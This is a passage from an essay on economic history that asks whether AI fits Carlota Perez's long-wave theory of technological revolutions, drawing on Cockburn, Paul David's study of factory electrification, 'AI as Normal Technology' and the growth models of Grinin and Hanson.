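| **A method of invention** | Algorithms for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

Cockburn and colleagues thought only a handful of earlier technologies, including the optical lens, belonged in the same category as deep learning. Spectacles were useful in themselves, but microscopes and telescopes mattered more because they opened new fields of science. Deep learning might do something similar wherever research depends on classification or prediction. Their example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market.

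They examined scientific papers and American patents on AI from 1990 to 2015 to see whether deep learning was spreading as they expected. After 2009, publications on learning systems shifted markedly towards applications. This is evidence that researchers in many fields were trying the technique, but not that it made them more productive.

They were describing a tool for human scientists. They expected it to replace much routine, labour-intensive research, but noted that recent advances still needed "a significant level of human planning" and worked only on fairly narrow problems. By that description, the AI of the 2010s was more like the microscope than a researcher, so it could be a method of invention and still be part of another ordinary wave.

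### Evidence from Spanish manufacturers

If AI makes research more productive, companies that adopt it should find research more profitable and spend more on it. Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a method of invention*, tested this prediction with a survey of 1,015 Spanish manufacturing firms. They compared how much firms that used AI in 2018 and firms that did not spent in 2022 on research and development (R&D) and on new equipment for improving their products. They adjusted for size, industry, region, foreign ownership, the share of engineers and graduates on the staff, and links with universities and other research partners.

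About 46% of the AI users spent money on R&D in 2022, compared with 24% of the other firms. After the adjustments, the AI users were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so, less than half the original gap. They were also 9 points more likely to do research in-house and 8.6 points more likely to buy new equipment. The difference in outsourced research was too small to distinguish from chance.

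AI use was associated with more R&D in high-tech industries and more spending on equipment in low-tech ones. Arenas Díaz and colleagues also report that large firms accounted for most of the overall result. Among firms above the median size of 72 employees, AI users were 10.5 percentage points more likely to do R&D, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.7 points among smaller firms. But the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that size matters.

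Arenas Díaz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the extra spending, and their data could not easily show it. Only 10 firms adopted AI between 2018 and 2022 and only 7 gave it up, so very few firms could be compared before and after a change. The analysis also does not adjust for each firm's research spending in 2018. Firms with active laboratories may have been the first to try AI.

The survey's definition of AI was also broad. It covered machine learning, computer vision and language processing, as well as drones and self-driving vehicles, which Cockburn and his co-authors would not class as methods of invention. Its measure of AI use dates from 2018, before companies had access to modern language models.

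Even a causal link would not show whether AI was helping researchers or replacing them. A better tool makes each researcher more valuable, so a firm might hire more of them and spend more on R&D. A firm that automated its researchers' work might also increase its R&D spending by buying computers, or it might cut its research budget and still produce more inventions. Economists would need to know how many inventions each firm produced and how much of the research people still did to tell these cases apart.

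## Carlota Perez's argument that AI belongs to the computer revolution

AI has uses in every kind of mental work, including the research that leads to new industries, whereas the microscope served only a few sciences and hybrid breeding served agriculture. Because every industry depends on mental work, AI has uses in all of them. This generality is the main reason to think AI might not fit into the sequence of technological revolutions at all.

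Perez (2024), who proposed that sequence, makes the main reply in *What Is AI's Place in History?* She argues that AI is part of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, and that a technology can have many uses without being a revolution.

### The argument from generality

Perez's own career illustrates how earlier revolutions gave way to new ones. In the mid-1970s she was in Venezuela, studying why the price of oil had jumped from about $2 to $7.50 a barrel. As she recalls in Lebdioui (2025), *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she went through the main technologies developed since the car and found that all of them used oil or electricity or contained petrochemicals. She concluded that, with oil expensive, cheap microelectronics would drive innovation instead. Oil had supplied a whole economy with fuel and raw materials, but people had to find its replacement without its help.

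AI that did research could help to invent the technologies behind the next wave of growth. If the software market became saturated, the same systems could work on batteries, proteins or building materials. A technology that helped to start the sixth revolution and then the seventh would not belong to any single wave. In *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (The Irish Times, 2025), John Thornhill notes that AI is already speeding up biotechnology, robotics and materials science, and wonders whether AI companies could become healthcare, drug or driverless-car companies.

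The argument also challenges Perez's rule that a revolution begins only after the previous one is exhausted. If AI made it cheap to search for radically new technologies, companies would not need a crisis to make them search.

Nobody knows how much better language models could get. With personal computers, the web and smartphones, by contrast, people knew the physical limits on what could happen in the following year, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out in *AI eats the world* (2025). Language models might still be close to their limit, but the age of the chip industry is a poor guide to how close.

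### From a definition to a third leap

In her 2002 book, Perez defined a technological revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations". She accepts that AI is a revolutionary technology that will transform or eliminate many industries and create others. But she argues that no single technology, however powerful, can sustain decades of growth, so AI alone cannot be a technological revolution.

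She then places AI in the same constellation as the internet and microprocessors, because AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors, and all of them mechanise mental rather than manual work. On this view, the generality of AI is a feature of the whole computer revolution. Computers were changing mental work such as calculation, filing and correspondence long before language models existed.

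The computer revolution has made one big leap since the microprocessor, in the 1990s, when the American government handed the internet over to private companies. Perez thinks AI, along with robotics and internet-connected devices, may become the next leap.

Under Perez's rule about single technologies, AI could still start a new revolution by becoming the centre of a new constellation of technologies. She dates the computer revolution from the microprocessor, which was also a single technology until people developed personal computers, software and networks around it.

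AI's dependence on older technology doesn't settle whether it belongs to the computer revolution either. Cars needed steel and microprocessors needed electricity, yet each began a new revolution. Perez traces the main innovations of the computer revolution to the Cold War, which belongs to the age of mass production. If a technology belonged to whichever revolution supplied its parts, all five revolutions would count as one.

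Perez gave a more useful test in the interview with Lebdioui. A set of technologies is a revolution if it raises productivity across the economy, draws on skills that reinforce each other, and provides a new infrastructure that expands markets. She said green technologies do not qualify because being an expert in solar power does not make someone an expert in wind power, whereas knowledge of microelectronics, software, the internet and AI fits together.

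Today's AI clearly belongs with computing by the test of shared skills. It also reaches its customers over the existing internet. AI does require a great deal of construction. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone were due to spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026, according to The Irish Times. But a data centre mainly produces a service, whereas canals, railways and the internet gave sellers access to more distant buyers.

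But AI that did research might undermine this test. Wind and solar power lack synergy, in Perez's sense, because human experts specialise. An AI system with expert knowledge of both, and of materials and biology, could carry ideas between fields that few people master together. Technologies that now look unrelated might then develop as a group, and a constellation's boundary would no longer depend on what one person can learn.

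### Plastics, electricity and steel

Perez supports her classification with four technologies that appeared while an earlier revolution was under way.

| Technology | Revolution under way | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer steel, 1860s | Steam and railways | A key input of the next revolution |
| Electricity, late nineteenth century | Steel and heavy engineering | A branch of that revolution, then part of the basis for mass production |
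| Plastics and other synthetics, 1930s | Mass production | Absorbed into mass production |
| Early computers, 1950s and 1960s | Mass production | The core of the next revolution, after the microprocessor |

Perez's closest parallel to AI is plastics. In the 1930s, industry developed polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber, and she writes that synthetic materials, like AI, had "near-infinite uses". They spread to every industry from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But they fitted into the existing world of cheap oil and mass consumption, so they did not start a new revolution.

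This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a wide range of uses is enough to set AI apart, but it doesn't address the argument about research. Nylon could replace silk in stockings, but it couldn't help chemists discover the next polymer. The essay doesn't discuss a technology that does the inventing, so the analogy leaves out the property that might make AI different.

In Perez's account, electrical engineering became one branch of the steel and heavy engineering revolution from the 1890s, and electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. She still says that electricity "certainly looked like a revolution". It freed factories from elaborate systems of belts, let cities spread along tramlines and helped make skyscrapers possible.

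But electricity did not fade with the age of steel. Mass production relied on it, and so do computers, so it has served three revolutions in a row. This history counts against assigning AI permanently to the wave in which AI appeared. It also gives defenders of the long-wave framework some of their best evidence that a general technology can outlive several waves without ending them. Electricity spread to nearly every activity and has lasted for well over a century, yet by Perez's count technological revolutions still came and went.

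A third possibility is that a technology serves two revolutions, as Bessemer steel did. Steel replaced brittle iron in the railway age, and later processes made it so cheap that it became a key input of the next revolution. Perez concludes that a new technology of this kind either blends into the current revolution or is a forerunner of the next. Of her four examples, only plastics just blended in. She thinks AI will certainly become part of the computer revolution but could also prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps by combining with biotechnology and new materials.

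Perez's dates imply that the revolutions following Bessemer steel and early computers began roughly 5 to 20 years after those technologies appeared. A similar delay after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the start of the sixth revolution between the late 2020s and the early 2040s. Two cases are too few to support a forecast, but they give a rough idea of how long before a revolution a "forerunner" might appear.

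By then the computer revolution might be far from finished. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a blogger who has discussed the theory with Perez since 2005, says a deployment period usually lasts 20 to 30 years. Perez thinks the golden age of computing has not begun, so even if it started in 2026, it would last until at least 2046. A sixth revolution in the 2030s would overlap with it and break the waiting rule. If the sixth revolution waited, it would start at least 75 years after the fifth did, a longer gap than any before. If her reading of AI is right, then either the waiting rule or the half-century rhythm is in doubt, even if people continue to do all the research.

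### AI inside the chip era

Massimo Moggi, an internet and AI specialist affiliated with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of computing. *The AI Regime* (Moggi 2026) treats semiconductors as the underlying paradigm of the digital economy since the 1970s. It identifies three successive "regimes" within that paradigm, meaning patterns of innovation and competition. In the first, the internet connected people; in the second, platforms such as social networks profited from data and network effects; and in the third, AI now makes computing power the main source of value.

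Moggi's main evidence is AI's dependence on chips. Large models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and successive generations have needed far larger training runs. A shortage of advanced chips or energy can therefore hold AI back directly. Moggi also argues that large language models extended deep learning rather than introducing a fundamentally new way of learning. The changes were in scale, infrastructure and the structure of the industry.

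AI depends on chips, but this does not show that AI will mature when chips do, because the rapid gains in software that Chan and colleagues reported also drive AI's progress. If AI systems came to do most of the work of designing chips, progress in chips would depend on AI as much as AI depends on chips, and it would be arbitrary to call one the paradigm and the other a regime within it.

The history of AI lends some support to the idea of exhaustion. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers wrote explicit rules for computers to follow. According to Moggi, this approach ran into limits because collecting expert knowledge was costly and the resulting systems could not handle ambiguity. Researchers then turned to methods that learn from data, which Moggi considers a fundamental change in how AI produces knowledge. People found this new approach after the old one was exhausted. To keep research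 going indefinitely, AI would also have to be able to replace its own methods.

### AI as the end of the digital wave

Some followers of Perez think the computer revolution is nearly over and that AI is its last stage. The best-known version comes from Nicolas Colin, a former French official who co-founded a European start-up accelerator. In an interview with Hidden Forces (2025), a podcast, Colin discussed the view that AI intensifies a 50-year-old paradigm of computing and networks. The futurist Andrew Curry summarises Colin's evidence in Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025):

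- Funding for start-ups collapsed in 2022, perhaps because good ideas had become obvious to large companies as well.
- The AI boom came from big technology companies spending heavily on problems they already understood, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computing power.
- Digital technology had reached most of the sectors where it could plausibly work, leaving difficult ones such as healthcare, education and construction.

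Colin compares AI to lean production, which made mass production more efficient in the 1970s by reducing waste and delay, but did not replace it. Curry compares AI to British motorways and ring roads. Many were still being built in the 1970s, after the microprocessor had arrived, and they later made out-of-town superstores possible. They changed daily life, but they extended the age of the car rather than starting a new age.

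Colin also thinks the start of a new revolution is normally hard to see. Investment is patchy at first, and people recognise the decisive invention only afterwards. AI arrived with enormous publicity and budgets, which Colin takes as a sign of a mature industry.

Curry made the case again in April 2026 on The Next Wave, a site about the future. According to daily.dev's summary, *AI could be the end of the digital wave, not the next big thing*, the essay's evidence includes declining profit margins at software companies such as Notion and the claim that only 8% of people pay for AI.

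This evidence is mixed. OpenAI had Microsoft's funding, but it was less than seven years old when it released ChatGPT, so the breakthrough did not come from an established giant alone. Few people may have been paying for AI, but 700 million were using ChatGPT every week by August 2025. Colin's third indicator conflicts with the rest of the theory. If healthcare and construction mark the natural limits of computing, AI should struggle there too, yet Colin expects AI to bring computing into these "previously untouchable sectors". These sectors make up a large part of the economy, so a technology that transformed them would have plenty of growth left.

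These indicators all concern companies and markets, so they could show that investors should expect ordinary profits from AI, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can find new technologies. A mature industry could still produce the tool that starts the next revolution, as the mass-production age produced computers.

The historian Ada Palmer also sees AI as part of a single computer revolution, but her analogy suggests a much longer one. In an interview that Raven quotes in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, Palmer compares personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI to the successive effects of Gutenberg's printing press, which included pamphlets and newspapers. The first printed newspapers appeared about 150 years after the press. If computing follows that pattern, the computer revolution could continue for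 another century.

### Whether anything could refute the classification

Perez classifies technologies by how they are related, not by how fast they improve, so no rate of progress would contradict her classification. Even if AI made the world economy grow by 30% a year, she could still place AI in the computer revolution, because it would run on microprocessors and reach its users over the internet. If AI created large new industries in biotechnology and materials, she could call those industries the sixth revolution.

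Even if AI belongs to the computer revolution, the long waves may or may not continue. AI could keep that revolution from ever running out, or it could start the next one decades early.

Perez's theory makes predictions about phases that could fail, but she has revised the timing. Her 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point of the computer revolution. In 2019, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery, she compared the present to the 1930s and said there had been two frenzies but no golden age. By 2024 she thought computing had reached the threshold of a golden age, and in 2025 she told Thornhill, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

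In a 2022 post listed on the *Articles and Blogs* page of her website, Carlota Perez gives six reasons for the delay, chiefly the rise of China and a global financial system cut off from production. These reasons may be correct, but if a turning point can last for more than two decades, it is hard to say when the theory has failed.

Thornhill, following Perez's model, sees the spending on AI as the mania of an installation period, with the golden age still to come, while Colin sees it as a sign that computing has entered its final phase. If people using the framework can place the same boom at either end of a golden age, it is little help in predicting how soon the computer revolution will be exhausted.

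The waiting rule is easier to test. It would fail if a new constellation, with its own cheap input and infrastructure, took off while the leading computing industries were still raising productivity and finding new customers. Perez describes several industries running out of productivity gains and new customers at once in the 1970s, and that description gives a standard for judging whether computing is exhausted. For a fair test, her followers would have to apply the standard before the next revolution arrived, because afterwards they could always find some sign that the old one had been exhausted.

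Perez does not appear to have publicly discussed AI that improves itself or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The 2024 essay doesn't discuss either, and in the long interview with Lebdioui, from October 2025, she mentions AI only as the latest addition to the information revolution. That interview was still the newest on the *Interviews and Podcasts* page of her website in August 2026, and no title there refers to either subject. Her next book is about how governments, businesses and civil society shape technological revolutions.

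Her general view of technology does suggest a reply. She told Lebdioui that more is always technologically feasible than is socially acceptable, and more is socially acceptable than is profitable. Automated research would greatly expand what is feasible, but companies would still build only what was profitable, and governments would still influence what that was. The waves could therefore keep their rhythm despite many more inventions, if profit and politics set that rhythm rather than a shortage of ideas.

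## The argument that adoption and institutions set the pace

If profit and politics set the pace of the long waves, AI could improve very quickly without shortening them. The obvious objection is that phases lasting decades cannot describe a technology whose leading products are out of date within a year. Deployment periods in Perez's scheme last 20 to 30 years, while Chan and colleagues estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. At that rate, efficiency would double about 67 times in a 25-year deployment period.

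*Beyond the AI hype* (2025), a briefing from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds reasons to expect AI to spread quickly as well as improve quickly. Electricity needed new wiring in every building, and the internet needed cables and modems, but people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. They can often put the same model to a new use just by writing an instruction. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. CFG concedes that physical work may take longer to change.

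### Invention, products and adoption

The main reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It classes AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. The essay separates inventing new AI methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them and from people and firms deciding to adopt those products. Each step has its own limits on speed. A doubling time measured in months describes only the first step, but economic effects depend on all three.

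Adoption matters because it determines how many years a gain is spread over. Suppose AI will eventually raise output by 50%. If the economy takes 40 years to absorb it, AI adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth, which would look like an ordinary long wave. If it takes 10 years, AI adds about 4 points a year. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but note that economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies.

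Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to predict what would follow the AI-rich economy they described. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they wrote, could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their essay is therefore much more relevant to how long AI will take to transform the economy than to whether another wave would follow.

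In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that they are probably closer to the truth than their opponents about the labour market up to 2035. But in *ai is not normal technology*, a version for the forum LessWrong, she or he argues that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This criticism is fair, because electric motors also had little effect on productivity for decades before suddenly having a large one.

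Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace, but they concede more than the 2025 essay did. That essay rejected a "fast takeoff" and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In the sequel, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although they think AI is still far weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers.

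Kapoor and colleagues concede most on whether the delays might be shortened. Enthusiasts predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that slow trials are an obstacle, but they treat this as the "starting point" of the analysis and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. If reform can shorten the delays, they don't guarantee that a wave will last for any particular time.

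### Why electric motors took four decades

The most detailed evidence for slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how American factories switched from steam to electricity. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) dates the first central power stations to 1881. The next table combines his figures with those in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

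| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in American factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the improvement reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

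In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts and added electric motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The big gains came only when every machine had its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that these gains in output per worker and per unit of capital mattered more than the energy that factories saved.

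The change was slow partly because old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Part of that fall depended on politics, because power companies could build efficient regional networks only after they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

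Then the First World War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker. More young Americans were finishing high school, and the new factories needed people who could learn one routine after another. Good conditions for investment in the 1920s let firms build plants designed for electricity from the start.

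The timing of the surge also has a mathematical explanation. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after adoption has passed 50%. If the technology spreads along an S-curve and halves the costs of each firm that adopts it, firms switch fastest when half of them have adopted it. But average costs keep falling after that, so each further saving is a larger percentage of the average, and productivity growth peaks when adoption reaches about 59%.

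David took the idea of a long transition partly from a 1986 paper by Freeman and Perez, so his work is not a fully independent test of long-wave theory. It also does not fit Perez's dates well, because slow adoption delayed electricity's largest benefit to factories until the 1920s, when the next revolution, mass production, was already under way.

Electrification took less than four decades in Britain. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that late adopters can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Some of the American delay was therefore time spent learning how to design an electric factory. But British manufacturing gained less from electrification, perhaps because Britain had fewer suitably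 educated workers. Its productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937.

### How far people and firms have adopted AI

Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after they became a mass-market product, and the internet had reached about 20% after two years. But a computer cost far more than trying a chatbot, so the comparison exaggerates how much more eager people were to use AI.

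Most people also used AI only occasionally. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan points out that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Electric motors were at roughly the same stage in American factories in the 1890s. The survey predates most AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, so the share is probably higher now.

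Past rates of adoption give a standard for judging how fast AI is spreading. David found that computers' share of the services American firms got from their equipment grew by about 26% a year between 1979 and 1997. The share of factory power from motors attached to individual machines grew at the same rate between 1899 and 1914. If AI's share of working hours grew that quickly from its 2024 level, it would pass 50% between 2035 and 2044. The real dates would be somewhat later, since growth along an S-curve slows as it nears the middle. David warned against this kind of forecast, because the path of a new technology depends on decisions people have yet to make. But if AI assisted with half of all work by 2030, it would clearly have spread faster than those earlier technologies did.

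Many more companies use AI than have reorganised around it. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which CFG cites, 65% of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI, nearly double the share ten months earlier. Yet DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that only 1% of firms describe their use of AI as "mature", meaning it has changed how they work on a large scale. Companies' self-descriptions are a rough guide, but the gap is wide enough to support DeLong's comparison with factories that installed motors but kept their old layout.

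Observers still saw slow adoption in 2026. In *The Pace of AI Adoption and the Future of Work*, the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides (2026) blamed inadequate infrastructure, limited data, and uncertainty about the technology and its regulation, which made companies hesitate. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and thought society resisted change more than in earlier periods. Lambert, an AI researcher, based this impression partly on conversations during a few weeks away from work.

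### AI that does the adapting

The comparison with electricity assumes that people have to do all the adapting. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but AI may be able to do some of the work of reorganizing the workplaces that adopt it.

David thought that the personal computer raised productivity so little at first partly because it was so general. Each organisation had to fit it to particular tasks, and staff spent a lot of time learning and maintaining new systems. Companies also kept adding to the old programs on their mainframes (large central computers) without rewriting them to make good use of faster machines. Like the old factories, those programs were too expensive to replace while they still worked.

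In 2026, AI made some replacements of this kind much cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the system behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which is roughly three to seven times as long.

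These are favourable cases. Both organisations make software for a living, and Bun belongs to Anthropic. When engineers rewrite a program, they can check the new version against the old one, which makes mistakes easier to find. If the new version behaves like the old one, its users do not have to change how they work. A hospital replacing its records system might save months of programming but still need years to agree on new routines for its wards.

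Companies' own accounts of such projects can also leave out a lot. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of adoption consists of tasks like these.

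### Which delays would remain

AI can shorten delays in adoption when the time is spent writing, planning or learning from other people's experience. Once one company has found a good way to reorganise, an AI system could help thousands of others copy it, much as Britain copied American electrification.

Regulation is harder to speed up, since it depends on political decisions and on evidence that takes time to collect. Researchers need five years to show directly that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. Regulators could accept earlier signs or simulated results, but they would first need reasons to believe that these predict the real outcome.

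Better evidence does not always produce trust, either. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some rules forbid AI from giving legal advice. Professional bodies and voters may have interests or values that a good safety record would not change.

Construction takes time, although Britain's grid shows that it can be quick once a government has made a decision. Existing equipment often delays adoption for longer. A factory owner who wants to keep costs down will scrap a working plant only when building and running a new one would cost less than running the old one. The more AI improves new plants, the sooner that happens. New companies can also start without old equipment or habits, though they still need customers and permits.

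The obstacles are weakest inside the AI companies. A company that invents a better model can use it at once to work on the next one, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. Inventions could therefore accumulate much faster than the rest of the economy could use them.

### A delay or a ceiling

Whether slow adoption would preserve the long waves depends on how it slows growth. It might simply delay the effect of each invention, which could take perhaps 30 years to spread. If AI then doubled the rate of invention, growth would eventually double too. Explosive growth in useful inventions would lead to explosive growth in output a few decades later, so slow adoption would only postpone the break from the long waves.

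Alternatively, there may be a limit to how much change an economy can absorb in a year, however many inventions are available. Such a limit would rule out explosive growth while it lasted. The history of electrification is better evidence for a delay than for a limit, because nearly every branch of American manufacturing sped up at once when conditions were right. David's work on computers gives more support to a limit. He argued that constant innovation prevented people from settling into routines and becoming efficient at them. AI models that change every few months could have the same effect, unless AI also spared people the work of adjusting.

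Even a limit on how fast the economy can adopt inventions would not preserve the long waves. Suppose that new inventions could raise output by 10% a year but the economy can absorb only 4%. After ten years, the unused inventions could raise output by another 75%. If invention then stopped, the economy could still grow by 4% a year for 14 years by working through the backlog. Growth would be slow compared with the pace of invention, but steady. Long-wave theory explains downswings by a shortage of profitable opportunities, and an economy with a permanent backlog of inventions would not have that shortage.

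The long waves would continue only if adoption itself came in bursts. Perez's theory explains how it could, since it holds that governments reform institutions mainly under the pressure that follows a crash. But the timing would then depend on politics and finance, and neither requires a fifty-year cycle. In the United States, cheap power, the end of mass immigration and a good climate for investment coincided in the 1920s. David and Wright regard the changes in technology and the labour market as largely independent of each other, so there is no reason to expect such a coincidence every fifty years.

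## Long-run histories in which the waves come to an end

If nothing guarantees a fifty-year rhythm, the long waves may belong to one period of history. Some long-wave theorists think so, and expect the waves to fade out this century and leave a slower, calmer economy. Other writers, who look at growth over thousands or even millions of years, treat the whole industrial era as a single stage that may give way to a much faster one, in which output might double in months or even weeks.

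### Production revolutions that keep getting shorter

Grinin and colleagues fit the long waves into a scheme that covers the last 40,000 years. They divide history into four "production principles", or basic ways of producing what societies live on, separated by the agrarian revolution, the industrial revolution and a "Cybernetic Revolution" that began in the 1950s. Each principle passes through six phases. With each revolution, the new technology appears in the first phase, spreads in the second and matures in the third. Society then exploits its full potential, until elements of the next principle emerge in the sixth phase.

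| Production principle | Dates | Total length | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 38,000–8000 BC | 30,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,500 years |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BC–AD 1430 | 9,400 years | 2,700 years | 600 years |
| Trade-industrial | 1430–1955 | 525 years | 170 years | 25 years |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955 to 2090–2115 | 135–160 years | 40–45 years | 10 years |

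The phases shrink in similar proportions each time. The first takes up about 30% of the total and the last about 5 to 7%. Most of the bottom row is a forecast that assumes these proportions will hold again.

The overall shortening is much less regular. The agrarian principle lasted about a third as long as the hunter-gatherer one, but the industrial principle lasted about an eighteenth as long as the agrarian one. At the first ratio, the cybernetic principle would last about 165 years, close to the forecast, but at the second it would have lasted about 30 years and ended in the 1980s.

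In this scheme the long waves appear only around 1760, in the third phase of the industrial principle, and are the mechanism through which that principle developed. Grinin and colleagues find that each phase corresponds to one wave on average, but the number varies widely. The four phases up to 1955 correspond to 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 waves.

### A weak seventh wave

Grinin and colleagues expect a sixth wave to run from about 2020 to the 2060s or 2070s. During its upswing, in the 2030s or 2040s, the Cybernetic Revolution would enter its final phase, in which "self-regulating systems" spread through the economy. These systems respond to feedback from their surroundings and need little or no human control. They include AI systems, but also artificial organs with built-in sensors. The first breakthrough would come in medicine, because ageing societies need better care and longer working lives.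 Medicine would then combine with 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, computing and cognitive science. With so many new technologies, the upswing would be longer and stronger than the previous one, and the downswing after about 2050 would be mild.

The seventh wave would then be weak or fail to appear. One reason is that the phases of the production principle are getting shorter. In the early industrial era a phase lasted longer than a whole long wave, but by the late twenty-first century it would last only 10 to 20 years, less than a typical upswing or downswing. Another reason is that self-regulating systems and a more integrated world economy would make economic management far more effective. The third is that ageing, which speeds up medical technology at first, would leave nearly every country with an old population by the end of the century, and Grinin and colleagues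 think older people's conservatism would slow technological change. They expect the world to settle into "more calm and slow development", perhaps close to what people now call sustainable development.

They also describe a scenario with a strong seventh wave, in which the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution starts in the 2040s instead of the 2030s. The upswing of the sixth wave would then end before the new technologies arrive. The breakthrough would come during a short downswing and continue into a long, powerful seventh upswing. Whether the waves fade would therefore depend on a delay of about ten years, and the forecast's dates are uncertain by about that much.

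The recent AI boom does not fit the scheme well. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, dated the final phase to the 2030s or 2040s and expected its first breakthrough to be in medicine. They described the 1990s to the 2030s as a period of spreading and improving earlier inventions. Language models arrived in the middle of that period, and in software rather than medicine. Grinin and colleagues could still count them as an improvement to digital technology, much as Perez does.

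A bigger gap in this account is that AI regulates things but does not invent them. Better management might soften a downswing, but it would not supply new technologies once growth from the old ones had run out, whereas AI that did research might. The argument about ageing also assumes that people do the inventing. If machines did it, the conservatism of older people would matter less to research, though older voters and customers could still resist the resulting inventions.

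A 2022 study in the same tradition argues that AI could remove the downswing while growth stays high. In its model, companies' skills lead to innovations, innovations create markets, and those markets pay for better skills. If companies develop new skills before their existing markets fill up, growth doesn't pause. But each market has limited capacity, and in one of the study's simulations growth is rapid at first and then levels off. Growth continues only if radically new products keep arriving in time, and the study assumes this rather than deriving it from what AI can do.

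The study's evidence comes from American business cycles between 1854 and 2020. On average, expansions became 2.4 times as long and recessions roughly half as long. However, these cycles last a few years, and they have been getting longer since the Second World War, well before modern AI. The study also recommends automating slowly so that unemployment does not cause crises. It therefore does not support the idea that a burst of automated research would smooth the economy.

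### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson also sees the industrial era as one stage among several, but expects the next to be far faster. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He took most of the estimates from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived them largely from population figures. Hanson's preferred model describes history as a sequence of three growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate.

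| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
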